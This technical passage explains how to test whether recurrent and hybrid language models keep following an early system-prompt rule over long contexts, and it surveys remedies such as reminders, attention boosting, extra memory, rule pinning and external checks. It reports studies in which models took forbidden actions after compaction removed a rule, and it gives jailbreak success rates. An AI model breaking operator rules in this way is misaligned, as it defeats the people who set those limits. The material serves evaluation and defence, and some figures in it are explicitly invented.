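These results all concern short prompts. Nobody appears to have published refusal rates for a purely recurrent chat model at increasing context lengths. In the closest test, Bosco and Srinivasan added up to 256 sentences, a moderate amount of text, to harmful requests, and their classifier could still detect the harm from Falcon-Mamba's activations. They didn't measure whether the model itself kept refusing.

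## Designing a test that separates architecture from other causes

If the office assistant runs on a hybrid and emails the price list late in the day, the recurrent layers are only one possible cause. To show that they caused the failure, a tester needs a second model that differs only in its layers and still obeys the rule under the same conditions. No released pair of models differs only in layers, but several come close. Because these pairs are mismatched in different ways, a result that appears in two of them is much more convincing than a result from one.

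### Choosing models that differ mainly in their layers

NVIDIA's models cover the widest range of designs. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) compared an attention-based model, a pure Mamba-2 model and a hybrid, each with about 8 billion parameters and trained on the same 3.5 trillion tokens in texts of 4,096 tokens. But these are base models that weren't trained to follow a system prompt. Li and Merrill (2026) also point out in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* that, besides the hybrid's recurrent layers, the attention-based model and the hybrid differ in normalization, position encoding, attention configuration and activation functions.

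Among models with instruction training, the best-documented match is Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI. Olmo 3 has eight layers of full attention and 24 layers of sliding-window attention, which reaches back only 4,096 tokens. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced those 24 layers with Gated DeltaNet layers and kept the other eight. Once the email rule is more than 4,096 tokens back, only the eight full-attention layers can look it up directly in either model, so the comparison mainly tests what the other 24 contribute. It can't test how a hybrid compares with a model in which every layer can search the whole text.

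The two Olmo models also differ in their data mix, learning-rate schedule and some of their tuning data. Position encoding, the signal that marks where each token is, matters more for a test of length. Olmo 3 keeps this signal in long texts, and the released hybrid drops it. On RULER at 64,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored 70.9 and the released hybrid 85.0, but a version of the hybrid that handled positions as Olmo 3 does scored only 76.9. More than half of the 14-point advantage therefore disappeared when the position encoding matched. (The split isn't clean, because the recurrent layers may be what allows the hybrid to do without the signal.)

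IBM's Granite-4.0-Micro and Granite-4.0-H-Micro are a simpler choice. Soule and Bergmann describe both as dense models with 3 billion parameters. *IBM's Granite 4.0 family of hybrid models uses much less memory*, in The Decoder, puts their shared training data at 22 trillion tokens. But as noted earlier, they differ in width and position encoding.

To test a purely recurrent chat model, a tester can compare it with the attention-based model it was converted from. In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) replaced all the attention layers of Qwen2.5 Instruct models with recurrent ones, then trained the new models to imitate the originals. They released versions with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The rest of each converted network starts from the original's weights, so the two have far more in common than two separately trained models would.

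| Models | Designs | Main mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA 8B set | Attention, Mamba-2, hybrid | No instruction training; position encoding, normalization, activation functions |
| Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B | Mostly sliding-window attention, hybrid | Position encoding, data mix, some tuning data |
| Granite-4.0-Micro and H-Micro | Attention, hybrid | Width, position encoding |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and QRWKV7-7B-Instruct | Attention, recurrent | Extra training on web text during conversion |

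The extra training is a serious flaw in the last pair. Goldstein and colleagues used general web text, mostly in pieces of 512 tokens, with a final stage at 16,384 tokens. A converted model might follow instructions badly because this training included no conversations, or stop following them in long texts because it included few long texts.

Two other conversion studies show how much the training method matters, since both improved their models without adding attention layers. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports that converted hybrids often collapse on long-context tasks, and that the best earlier method recovered only 68% of the original model's retrieval performance. The paper's new method recovered all of it. The hybrid generates long texts and the original model supplies the training signal, so the hybrid learns to recover from its own errors.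 In *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026), a converted Llama model followed instructions much better after the researchers merged it with models specialized in other subjects.

A sham conversion would control for this. The tester would train the original Qwen model on the same web text for the same number of tokens, but leave its attention layers in place. If it became as bad as the converted model at keeping the email rule, the web text would be the cause.

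Testers can also compare converted models that keep different numbers of attention layers. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) reports that long-context recall rises steadily with the number of attention layers kept, while commonsense reasoning hardly changes. A tester could measure compliance with the email rule across such a series. If compliance rose along with recall, the model would probably depend on looking the rule up. If only recall rose, it would be worth examining the recurrent states more closely.

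### What existing comparisons show

Merrill and colleagues compared how well the two Olmo models follow instructions after each stage of tuning. They used IFEval and IFBench, which contain instructions that a program can check, such as word limits. The table gives the scores.

| After training on | IFEval: Olmo 3 | IFEval: hybrid | IFBench: Olmo 3 | IFBench: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning examples | 77.9 | 80.4 | 30.0 | 31.6 |
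| Instruction examples | 81.7 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 29.0 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | 82.0 | 80.5 | 29.3 | 33.3 |

The recurrent layers did no obvious harm on short prompts. IFEval has only about 500 prompts, so differences in its scores could easily be due to chance. Merrill and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with longer contexts, and they left safety to future work.

The phonebook task described earlier is the closest thing to a matched test of an early instruction. Waleffe and colleagues ran it with the name either before or after the phonebook. When the name came only at the end, the attention-based model answered almost perfectly up to its training length of 4,096 tokens, while pure Mamba and Mamba-2 models began to fail at about 500. Giving the name first helped the recurrent models, but they still lost accuracy before 4,096 tokens. Their wrong answers when the name came last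 often shared several digits with the right number. A rule might also be partly retained, so tests should score its exceptions separately.

Li and Merrill tested recall over shorter distances. They wrote prompts that gave two people different roles, or two things different attributes, then added 32 to 1,024 tokens of filler and asked the model which was which. Olmo Hybrid did better than Olmo 3 on both tasks, but Olmo 3 was better at predicting the bracket or tag that closes an earlier one. Recurrent layers may be good at keeping track of people's roles, such as who is outside the company, at least across distances of up to about a thousand tokens.

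### Varying length and position

The main experiment measures compliance with no filler, then with 1,000 tokens of filler, doubling the amount until the text is at least twice as long as the model's longest training sequence. Doubling covers a wide range with few conditions and, as explained below, makes the shape of a decline easy to recognise.

The maximum length of training texts can differ between stages of a model's training. Olmo Hybrid was tuned on reasoning and instruction examples of up to 32,000 tokens and preference examples of up to 16,000. If its compliance falls between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, the cause might be that the tuning examples were too short, even if the model can still find facts at those lengths. Testing whether it can find a hidden sentence at the same lengths would help distinguish a failure to follow instructions from a failure to retrieve them.

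The tester should also put the same filler before the instruction in some runs and after it in others. Suppose there are $B$ tokens of filler before the rule and $A$ after it. In the simplest cases, pure decay with timescale $\tau$ and pure dilution of attention leave the rule with

$$\text{decay: } e^{-A/\tau}\qquad\qquad \text{dilution: } \frac{r\,e^{g}}{r\,e^{g}+A+B}$$

where $r$ is the rule's length in tokens and $g$ is how much higher its tokens score than the filler. Take a ten-token rule with $g=6$ and 32,000 tokens of filler. Under dilution, the rule gets about 11% of the attention wherever the filler goes. Under decay with a timescale of 32,000 tokens, it keeps 37% of its strength if the filler comes after it and 100% if the filler comes before it.

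In real models, filler placed before a rule can still interfere with it in the recurrent state, and attention layers may give more weight to recent text. A larger drop in compliance when the filler comes after the rule is therefore evidence of recurrent decay only if the matched attention-based model doesn't show it too.

Chat software normally puts the system prompt first, which makes it hard to place filler before it. Moving only the rule into a later user message would change its authority as well as its position. The simplest solution is to put the rule and the filler in one user message and swap their order. A separate run with the rule in a real system prompt can test whether the main result holds there too.

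### Varying the filler and the number of turns

Retention factors depend on the text, so the test needs more than one kind of filler. At each length, the tester could use a repeated paragraph, ordinary business documents, and dense material such as a contact list with hundreds of names and addresses. The contact list is the hardest case for the email rule because its entries resemble the rule's subject matter. None of the filler should show anyone sending or refusing to send email, or the test would also measure whether the model imitates what it reads.

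The test should also use several wordings of the rule. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* reports especially high information loss for organisation names, mathematical content and non-standard English dialects, so a rule against emailing "anyone outside Halden Freight" might fade faster than one against emailing "anyone outside the company".

In most real conversations, turns and tokens increase together, so testers have to vary them separately. One set of runs keeps the number of turns at ten and lengthens the messages, raising the total from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Another keeps the total at 32,000 tokens and divides it into 4, 16 or 64 turns. If compliance falls only in the second set, the instruction is unlikely to be fading over distance, because the distance hasn't changed. The cause is more likely to be the turn structure, such as confusion about who is speaking.

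### Controls for every length

The assistant's earlier replies should come from a script, so that every model reads the same history and no model can copy its own mistakes. The scripted replies must not break the rule. Ideally they shouldn't show it being followed either, so for the email rule they should deal with tasks that don't involve email. The disadvantage of a script is that each model reads replies it might not have written. A smaller set of runs in which the models write their own replies would show whether this matters.

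Each history then needs several endings, every one of them in a separate copy:

1. The supplier asks for the price list, and the tester records whether the assistant sends it.
2. The same request follows a history in which a harmless sentence of equal length replaces the rule. This gives the rate at which the assistant would have withheld the list anyway.
3. A colleague inside the company asks for the list. An assistant that refuses this request too hasn't kept the rule, only become more reluctant.
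4. The tester asks about the rule, as a recall probe.
5. The tester repeats the rule just before the supplier's request. If the assistant still sends the list, its problem at this length isn't memory of the original rule.

The recall probe needs plausible wrong answers. Afendulev and colleagues found that the hybrids they tested, when limited to their recurrent states, often reported that a list had contained "sunlight" when it had contained only "sunflower" and "moonlight". If the system prompt bans outside email and requires approval for calendar changes, the probe should offer "outside email requires approval" as one option. A model that has kept the parts of its rules but lost track of which parts go together may choose it.

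Testers also need to check the software at each length. Merrill and colleagues found that Olmo Hybrid's scores dropped sharply unless they turned off two optimisations in the program that ran it. One speeds up requests that share an opening, as hundreds of runs with the same rule would. The other seemed to introduce small numerical differences that built up as the recurrent state changed from token to token. Storing the state at higher precision restored scores to similar levels with that optimisation left on. Rounding error could therefore make a hybrid seem to forget more as the text grows, even if its design and training are not at fault. Testers should store the state in 32-bit precision and rule out approximate caches, such as the one by Liu and colleagues that rebuilds the state from recent text.

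### Measuring influence before behaviour changes

A rule's influence on a model can weaken for a long time before compliance falls. With an open-weight model, a tester can measure this weakening earlier by comparing the model's next-token probabilities with and without the rule.

Let $h_L$ be a history with $L$ tokens of filler that ends with the supplier's request. Let $P_{\text{rule}}$ be the model's next-token distribution when the rule comes before that history, and $P_{\text{none}}$ the distribution when a neutral sentence of equal length takes its place. The divergence between them is

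$$D(L)=\sum_x P_{\text{rule}}(x\mid h_L)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{rule}}(x\mid h_L)}{P_{\text{none}}(x\mid h_L)}$$

and the rule's influence is

$$I(L)=\frac{D(L)}{D(0)}$$

The influence is 1 with no filler and 0 when the rule no longer makes a difference. Dividing by $D(0)$ lets the tester compare models that respond to the rule with different strengths in short texts. The tester should average $D$ over many histories before dividing, because a single history with a small $D(0)$ can produce a huge ratio.

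As an invented example, suppose the next token decides between sending the list and declining. With no filler, the model declines with probability 95% if it has the rule and 20% if it doesn't. That gives

$$D(0)=0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.20}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.80}\approx1.34$$

After 64,000 tokens, the figures are 70% and 20%, so $D$ is about 0.58. The rule's influence has fallen to 0.43.

Most replies don't reveal the decision in their first token, so the tester can write one compliant reply, feed it to the model after both versions of the history, and average the divergence over the reply's tokens. Reasoning has to be off or fixed in advance, because otherwise different reasoning text would precede the reply in each run.

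This measure can mislead because, when the rule's effect is small, the divergence is proportional to the square of the change in the model's scores. If that change shrinks with a timescale of 100,000 tokens, the divergence shrinks with a timescale of only 50,000. A tester who wants to compare the divergence with a layer's retention factors should take its square root first.

The divergence also measures only how much a rule changes the model's output, not whether the change is toward obedience. A rule that garbled the output would have a large influence without producing any obedience. Li and Merrill's probes suggest a remedy: compare the log-probability of the right answer with that of a wrong one. For the email rule, the tester would calculate the log-odds of declining with the rule and subtract the log-odds without it. In the example, this difference falls from 4.3 to 2.2, so the rule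 still makes the model more likely to decline, but its effect on the log-odds is about half as large.

### Fitting a curve

Doubling the filler has a different effect under exponential decay, a power law and a sudden step. Under exponential decay, each doubling squares the remaining influence, so 0.9 becomes 0.81 and then 0.66. Under a power law, each doubling multiplies the influence by the same factor. With a step, the influence stays the same until some length, then drops abruptly. The table compares an exponential with a power law that has the same values at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens.

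| Filler (tokens) | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 8,000 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 16,000 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 32,000 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| 64,000 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 128,000 | 0.03 | 0.53 |

The curves would be indistinguishable in a test that stopped at 8,000 tokens, but their predictions differ greatly for the assistant's 100,000-token day.

With only seven or eight lengths, a flexible curve will fit almost any data. A better check is to fit each form to the shorter lengths and see which best predicts the results at the longest. The tester can repeat this on random resamples of the histories. If the best-predicting form keeps changing, the shape can't be determined from the data. To detect steps, the tester needs to fit each history separately, because averaging would hide them.

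The curve's shape doesn't identify the cause by itself. Dilution and a recurrent layer with many timescales can both produce a curve that looks like a power law, and either design could produce a step near the training length. The curve is most useful for predicting behaviour at lengths near those tested. The filler's position and the matched model provide better evidence about the cause.

### How many runs are enough

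In Gamage's test, 22 of Mistral's 30 reports contained no bullet points at turn 5, compared with 16 of 30 at turn 10. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% intervals for the true rates would be about 56% to 86% at turn 5 and 36% to 70% at turn 10, so the fall of 20 percentage points could be due to chance.

To detect a fall from rate $p_1$ to rate $p_2$ in four out of five experiments, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, each condition needs about

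$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent runs. For a fall from 90% to 80%, that is 196. A fall from 90% to 70% needs only 59, and a fall from 90% to 85% needs about 680.

Comparing architectures takes more runs because the tester has to measure whether one model falls further than the other, and all four rates are uncertain. If the attention-based model stays at 90% and the hybrid falls to 80%, the tester needs about 340 runs in each of the four conditions. Giving both models the same histories can reduce this number if they tend to succeed and fail on the same histories.

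The runs must also be independent. If 200 replies come from 20 histories, ten from each, and replies to the same history have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only about as much information as 36 independent replies. Writing 200 different histories and taking one reply from each is much better. Even then, a model that never breaks the rule in 200 independent runs could still have a violation rate of up to about 1.5%, which for a busy assistant might mean sending an outside email every week.

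Testing every combination of these conditions would take a lot of compute and is mostly unnecessary. The tester can start with two matched models, eight lengths from zero to 64,000 tokens, runs with and without the rule, and 400 histories. That makes 12,800 replies and about 200 million tokens of filler. The tester needs the other conditions only at one or two lengths where the models differ. The tester should choose the analysis before seeing the results, since with this many conditions some differences will appear by chance.

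### An invented example

Suppose a tester runs this experiment on an attention-based model and a hybrid that are as closely matched as the Olmo pair. The counts below are invented. Except in the last row, they show how many of 400 replies withheld the price list from the supplier.

| Condition | Attention-based | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, no filler | 372 | 368 |
| Rule, then 64,000 tokens of varied filler | 344 | 272 |
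| 64,000 tokens of varied filler, then rule | 348 | 340 |
| Rule, then 64,000 tokens of repeated filler | 348 | 336 |
| No rule, no filler | 80 | 88 |
| No rule, 64,000 tokens of varied filler | 84 | 92 |
| Rule, varied filler, rule repeated at the end | 368 | 364 |
| Recall probe correct after varied filler | 388 | 380 |

With varied filler after the rule, compliance fell from 93% to 86% in the attention-based model and from 92% to 68% in the hybrid. The hybrid's drop was 17 percentage points larger (95% interval about 10 to 24). Results hardly changed in the runs without the rule, so the filler didn't make the hybrid more likely to send price lists in general.

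When the filler came before the rule, the hybrid lost only 7 points, about the same as the attention-based model. Most of its extra loss therefore depended on what came after the rule, which counts against dilution. The hybrid also kept the rule much better through repeated filler, so the content of the later text mattered as well as its length. Both results fit a recurrent trace that fades or gets overwritten. The retention factors from the same runs could help separate fading from overwriting. If some heads kept nearly all of their early content and the rule's influence still fell, overwriting would be more likely.

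The hybrid answered the recall probe correctly 95% of the time, and repeating the rule restored its compliance to 91%. It could still recall the rule and follow it when reminded, but it followed the original statement less reliably than before.

Suppose the instruction's measured influence on the hybrid was 0.81 at 16,000 tokens, 0.66 at 32,000 and 0.43 at 64,000. Each doubling of the context length roughly squares the influence, which suggests exponential decay. If that pattern continued, the influence would be about 0.19 at 128,000 tokens.

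The tester would conclude that the rule loses its effect on this hybrid's behaviour as varied text accumulates, most likely because of the recurrent layers. That wouldn't establish the same for hybrids in general. Four hundred histories make the comparison between the two models fairly precise, but the test includes only one model of each design, and another training run might have turned out differently. Before attributing the loss to the architecture, the tester should repeat the main conditions on a second pair, such as the Granite models. Even then, the finding might not apply to Qwen, because Olmo Hybrid uses a variant of Gated DeltaNet that can reverse the sign of stored content as well as shrink it.

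### What each pattern of results points to

Several causes can operate at once, so a real experiment may match more than one row of this table.

| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Compliance is already low with no filler | Weak instruction training, or a rule the model can't carry out |
| Runs with and without the rule change by the same amount | A general change in behaviour, not loss of the rule |
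| Compliance falls only when filler follows the rule, and only in the recurrent or hybrid model | Decay or overwriting in the recurrent state |
| Compliance falls wherever the filler goes, but only in the recurrent or hybrid model | Interference in the recurrent state |
| Compliance falls wherever the filler goes, in both designs | Dilution of attention, or general weakness in long contexts |
| Compliance drops abruptly near a training length | Too little training on long texts |
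| Compliance falls with more turns but not with more tokens | Turn structure or confusion about roles |
| Compliance falls only when the model writes its own earlier replies | Imitation of its own violations |
| The recall probe succeeds, compliance falls, and repeating the rule restores it | The rule is still available, but the model no longer applies it reliably |
| Repeating the rule at the end doesn't help | Loss of general ability, or failure to recognise that the rule applies |
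| A converted model fails, and so does its sham conversion | The extra training, not the recurrent layers |
| The fall disappears when the software stores the state at higher precision | Rounding error |

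## Keeping instructions in force and checking that the remedy works

If a test shows that the office assistant breaks the email rule late in the day, the right remedy depends on the cause. Repeating the rule helps if it is too far back or if other text outweighs it, but a summary can omit the repeated rule along with the original. Most remedies also have drawbacks, such as extra tokens, lower scores on other tasks or more refusals of harmless requests. Nobody appears to have tested any of them on a safety instruction in a recurrent model over 100,000 tokens, so operators have to check that a remedy works at the lengths their assistant will reach.

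### Repeating the rule

The simplest remedy is to state the rule again, closer to the point where it matters. In a recurrent layer, each new copy leaves a fresh trace. If content decays with timescale $\tau$ and the newest copy should never fall below a fraction $f$ of its original strength, the copies can be at most

$$d=\tau\ln(1/f)$$

tokens apart. With a timescale of 10,000 tokens and a floor of one half, that is about 6,900 tokens. The assistant's day would need 14 repeats, or about 140 tokens for a ten-token rule. The formula covers only decay, so it can't show how strong a trace has to be for the model to follow it.

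*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared the timing and content of reminders in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four models took turns playing a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Every four turns, all four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The table shows how much each kind of reminder slowed the decline after turn 8.

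| Reminder | After turns 8, 16 and 24 | Whenever the score had drifted |
|---|---|---|
| Two sentences pointing back to the persona | 22% | 27% |
| The full persona again | 35% | 38% |
| A new instruction about what had drifted | Not tested | 87% |

Waiting for drift before sending a reminder did not work better overall than sending reminders on a fixed schedule, and it usually triggered four or five of the standard reminders instead of three. Reminders that stay in the context might do better than these figures suggest, because the software removed each reminder after a single reply. The judges scored the student's replies two at a time, so at least one reply in each pair had no reminder in its context.

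The 87% figure calls for more caution because a separate model wrote those instructions after seeing the student's ratings on the same 18 items used for the final score. Some of the gain may therefore come from coaching the student for the test. Tailoring the reminder to what the model is about to do still makes sense. When the supplier asks for the price list, "This address is outside the company, so do not email it" leaves less for the model to work out than a copy of the whole system prompt. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes software that inserts targeted reminders as user messages and uses counters to limit how often they repeat.

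How long reminders are needed may depend on the task. The student's symptoms were still fading at turn 28, whereas in *Drift No More?* (2025) drift settled at a stable level, and reminders at turns 4 and 7 shifted that level.

Ding and colleagues tried a single insertion of about 78 tokens, which they call an anchor. The anchor reminds the model that it is an AI without aesthetic preferences, then shows how to answer a request with one bare command. The table gives Claude Sonnet 5's average grades in ten coding sessions, where 3 means fully like the trained assistant.

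| Inserted text | Average grade |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| An unrelated exchange with the same structure | 1.90 to 2.16 |
| The anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions at the start and again just before the question | 2.99 |

The anchor still worked about 100 messages later. Stating its instructions twice worked at least as well, but it took about 160 tokens and the second copy always came right before the question. In four Claude models, the anchor, an identity reminder, also worked better in the conversation than in the system prompt.

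But the persona that the anchor restored came from training, not from an earlier instruction. The anchor also tells the model to deny having preferences just before a test that asks for its favourite programming language. The experiment therefore shows that a new instruction can last for 100 messages. On tasks with strict output formats, the anchor raised the pass rate from 82% to 90%, but an unrelated exchange raised it to 89%.

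### What a successful reminder reveals

If repeating the email rule restores compliance, the model can still follow the rule at that context length, and the original statement was probably too far back or outweighed by other text. An attention-based model could also start complying again, because the reminder gives it more entries to attend to and may counteract examples of rule-breaking in the text. The recovery therefore doesn't prove that a recurrent trace had decayed.

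The reminder might also help just by interrupting the conversation. In the Claude Sonnet 5 test, unrelated exchanges produced between a quarter and nearly half as much improvement as the anchor did. A tester should therefore compare the repeated rule with an irrelevant reminder of the same length and form, such as one about file names.

With an open-weight hybrid, a tester can also combine memories from two runs, as Afendulev and colleagues did. One run repeats the email rule just before the supplier's message, and the other puts a neutral sentence there. The model then processes the message with the recurrent states from the run with the reminder and the attention record from the run without it. If the assistant withholds the price list, a fresh trace in the recurrent states is enough to restore compliance. The opposite combination tests whether fresh attention entries are enough.

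Even a positive result with fresh recurrent states wouldn't prove that the instruction's original trace had faded, since a new trace could overcome competing text while the old one was still intact. The tester would also need evidence of fading, such as retention factors from the same run.

### Strengthening attention to the system prompt

If the rule is still in the attention record but gets too little weight, software can increase its weight directly. Li and colleagues, who measured drift between pairs of chatbots, proposed a method called split-softmax. At each step it adds up the attention on the system prompt, $\pi$, and changes the total to

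$$\pi'=\pi^k,\qquad 0\le k\le1$$

It then scales down the weights on all other tokens so that all the weights still sum to one. If the system prompt gets 1% of the attention, $k=0.8$ raises its share to 2.5% and $k=0.5$ raises it to 10%. The method needs no training, but it requires access to the model's internal computation.

Li and colleagues tested split-softmax on LLaMA2-chat-70B in 16-turn conversations and compared it with repeating the system prompt. Stronger settings of either method improved compliance but lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For the same loss on MMLU, split-softmax did as well as repetition or better on average. But it was most effective early in the conversation, while repetition worked better in later turns, which matter more for an assistant that runs all day. These results come from one older attention-based model and only five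 system prompts.

Split-softmax can act only on the attention layers of a hybrid model, so it might not help if the rule affects behaviour mainly through the recurrent states. If reasoning training has damaged the attention lookup, restoring the older query and key weights (QK-Restore) is a more direct repair.

Li and colleagues also tested classifier-free guidance, which doesn't depend on where the model keeps the rule. It runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

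$$\log \hat p=\log p_{\text{none}}+\alpha\,(\log p_{\text{rule}}-\log p_{\text{none}})+\text{constant}$$

In the invented example from the previous section, the assistant had a 70% chance of declining after 64,000 tokens with the rule and a 20% chance without it. Setting $\alpha=2$ would double the rule's effect on the log-odds and raise the 70% to about 96%. If the rule no longer had any effect, doubling it would change nothing. The method also roughly doubles the computation, and in the LLaMA test it worked very well in the first round but much less well later.

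A tester checking either method should include the request from a colleague inside the company and apply the same boost to a neutral system prompt, to see whether the method makes the assistant more reluctant in general.

### Adding memory that lasts

A model that loses early text from its recurrent state needs either slower decay, as in position-adaptive scaling, or another place to keep the text. Cui (2026), in *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention*, added a small exact memory to each layer of a Gated DeltaNet model. It keeps the keys and values of 64 tokens, chosen by how much each one changed the recurrent state:

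$$m_t=\beta_t\,\lVert v_t-\hat v_t\rVert$$

Here $v_t$ is the token's value, $\hat v_t$ is the value the state would have returned for the token's key, and $\beta_t$ is how strongly the layer writes the correction. The memory therefore favours tokens whose values the state predicted badly.

Cui trained models of 340 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, the model with the extra memory found a hidden item in 58% of tests, compared with 14% for the ordinary model. A version that kept the most recent tokens instead reached 24%. The extra memory raised peak memory use by only about 4%. But it didn't help on the hardest of the three single-item tests at 8,000 tokens, where the model scored 5% with it and 7% without it.

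The email rule might not get a place among the 64 tokens, because the score measures how surprising a token is, not how important. A system prompt may have some advantage, since the state starts empty and predicts nothing, so an early token's whole value counts as error. But 100,000 later tokens would compete for the same places. A designer could reserve places for the system prompt, although this is untested. Cui's tests measured recall rather than obedience, so a test of this remedy should score what the assistant does with the supplier's request.

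*Safin-1* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a different kind of extra memory. Some of the model's recurrent layers save a snapshot of their state every 512 tokens, and later tokens can read from the four snapshots that match best. The email rule would be in the first snapshot, saved before most of the day's text could weaken it. But the day would produce about 195 snapshots, and the first would have to be among the four that best match the supplier's message. Snapshots raised average retrieval from 15% to 32% at 32,000 tokens, twice the training length, in pure Gated DeltaNet models with 800 million parameters. The researchers also tested retrieval in small hybrids at up to 64,000 tokens.

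The same layers can read from a Safety State, a set of learned matrices that are present from the first token and don't change with the text. The researchers trained only these matrices, using 1,000 harmful requests and 915 harmless ones. They then measured how often jailbreaks (requests written to get around safety training) succeeded in models based on Qwen3.5 hybrids.

| Measure | 4B: without | 4B: with | 35B: without | 35B: with |
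|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | 6.7% | 3.8% | 5.9% | 2.8% |
| Harmless requests refused | 8.6% | 9.0% | 17.6% | 19.6% |
| Average of four ability tests | 71.6 | 69.9 | 82.1 | 78.6 |

A small weight update (LoRA) trained on the same data reduced jailbreaks less than the Safety State did and caused more unnecessary refusals, up to 27.6% in the larger model. But the Safety State had a drawback too, lowering the larger model's score on a competition mathematics test from 80.1 to 74.2.

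In training, each request followed 0, 512 or 2,048 tokens of harmless conversation. The published safety tests don't vary the context length, so they can't show whether the protection lasts over 100,000 tokens. The Safety State strengthens refusals in general but doesn't contain the company's email rule. To store that rule the same way, an operator would have to train a state on examples of it, then check that people inside the company could still get the price list.

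### Keeping rules out of the summary

None of these memory changes helps if compaction removes the rule from the text. A summary is usually meant to preserve what the assistant needs for its current task, such as open files and unfinished steps. A standing rule from the morning can look like old background, especially when the summary has to be short.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured this in seven models from different families. Each test session began with a rule, continued with ordinary work and ended with a request that conflicted with the rule. One of the nine tasks used a rule almost identical to our email rule, and others used a spending limit and a ban on deleting production data. A program checked the final tool call, so the score didn't depend on another model's judgment.

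No model broke a rule while the full text was in its context. The table shows what happened after one compaction and how often the models took the forbidden action without having been given the rule. Each single-model figure comes from 27 trials.

| Model | Never given the rule | After compaction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 41% |
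| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 30% |

On average, compaction removed nearly two-thirds of the rules' effect. The reduction for Qwen3.6-27B, a hybrid, was exactly average. Chen suggests that compaction can be worse than never stating a rule, but DeepSeek's difference was based on 27 trials and could be due to chance. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules, and by 62 for the email rule, but by only 6 for prohibitions that models already follow because of their training.

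Further tests suggest that models break rules because summaries leave them out, rather than because the context is long. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule when it had the full text of 5,900 tokens. When Chen gave it a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time, and putting the rule back into the same summary reduced this to zero. GLM-5.1's good result in the table came from the summaries it wrote. On the company rules, it had violations in 53% of trials when DeepSeek wrote the summary and in 7% when it wrote its own.

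The violation rate also depended on the compaction strategy. It was 38% when the software cut the oldest text, 36% with hierarchical compaction, 26% with a single summary, and zero when the software kept the beginning and end of the conversation. That last strategy worked because the rule was in the first turn, and it would not protect a rule that the user added midway through.

Rules are safer in the system prompt, because many frameworks don't compact it. In a comparison of three models, compaction caused no violations when the rule was in a preserved system message. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user instruction, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool.

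For rules outside the system prompt, Chen proposes pinning, in which the software stores each rule separately and inserts it word for word after every compaction. Pinning took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in all seven models. It also didn't make the models too cautious, as they completed 99% of permitted actions with pinned rules, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full text.

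Pinning requires a rule that the software can identify and quote. *Rhea* (2025) describes one way to find such rules, which is to search each user message for phrases such as "all future responses must" and pass less obvious cases to a small language model. To check the result, an operator should read the exact text that the assistant receives after each of several rounds of compaction. In Chen's tests without pinning, the violation rate reached 78% after four compactions.

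A recurrent model may need compaction less often, though this is an inference because Chen didn't compare architectures. Software compacts context partly to save memory, but Cui's ordinary Gated DeltaNet model had the same peak memory use, 0.72 GB, at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, so saving memory would be no reason to shorten its context. Fewer compactions would mean fewer chances to delete the email rule. The benefit would be smaller in hybrids, whose attention layers still keep a growing record, and would disappear if the software compacted every model's context at the same length.

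Avoiding compaction could also backfire. If a recurrent model forgets text that is further back, compacting the context while keeping the rule may be safer than leaving the rule 100,000 tokens back, because the model then has a fresh copy in a short context.

### Enforcing rules outside the model

An operator can put a check between the model and the action when a rule must not fail. *SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) did this for robot arms that had to move objects without touching an obstacle. A language model proposes a route, and a separate program compares it with the obstacle's measured position. If the gripper would come too close, the program rejects the route and the model must plan another. The system also chooses a safer angle for picking up or putting down an object near the obstacle.

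In 320 simulated trials, GPT-6 Astra avoided the obstacle 34.4% of the time without these additions and 91.9% with them. Its success at the task rose from 50.0% to 81.2%. The model had often mentioned the obstacle in its reasoning before the arm hit it, so Xu and colleagues attribute the collisions to poor planning rather than forgetting. External checks can therefore help whether a model has forgotten a rule or is ignoring it. However, they depend on accurate measurements and on covering every way the rule can be broken, and even with the additions, the arm disturbed the obstacle in about 8% of trials.

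The email rule is easier to enforce because the email tool can compare each recipient's domain with a list of company domains and block messages to any other domain. Unlike the rule in the context, this check works the same way after 100 tokens or 100,000. But it covers only email, so the assistant could still share the price list through a public link. A rule such as "do not reveal our negotiating position" is much harder to turn into a program.

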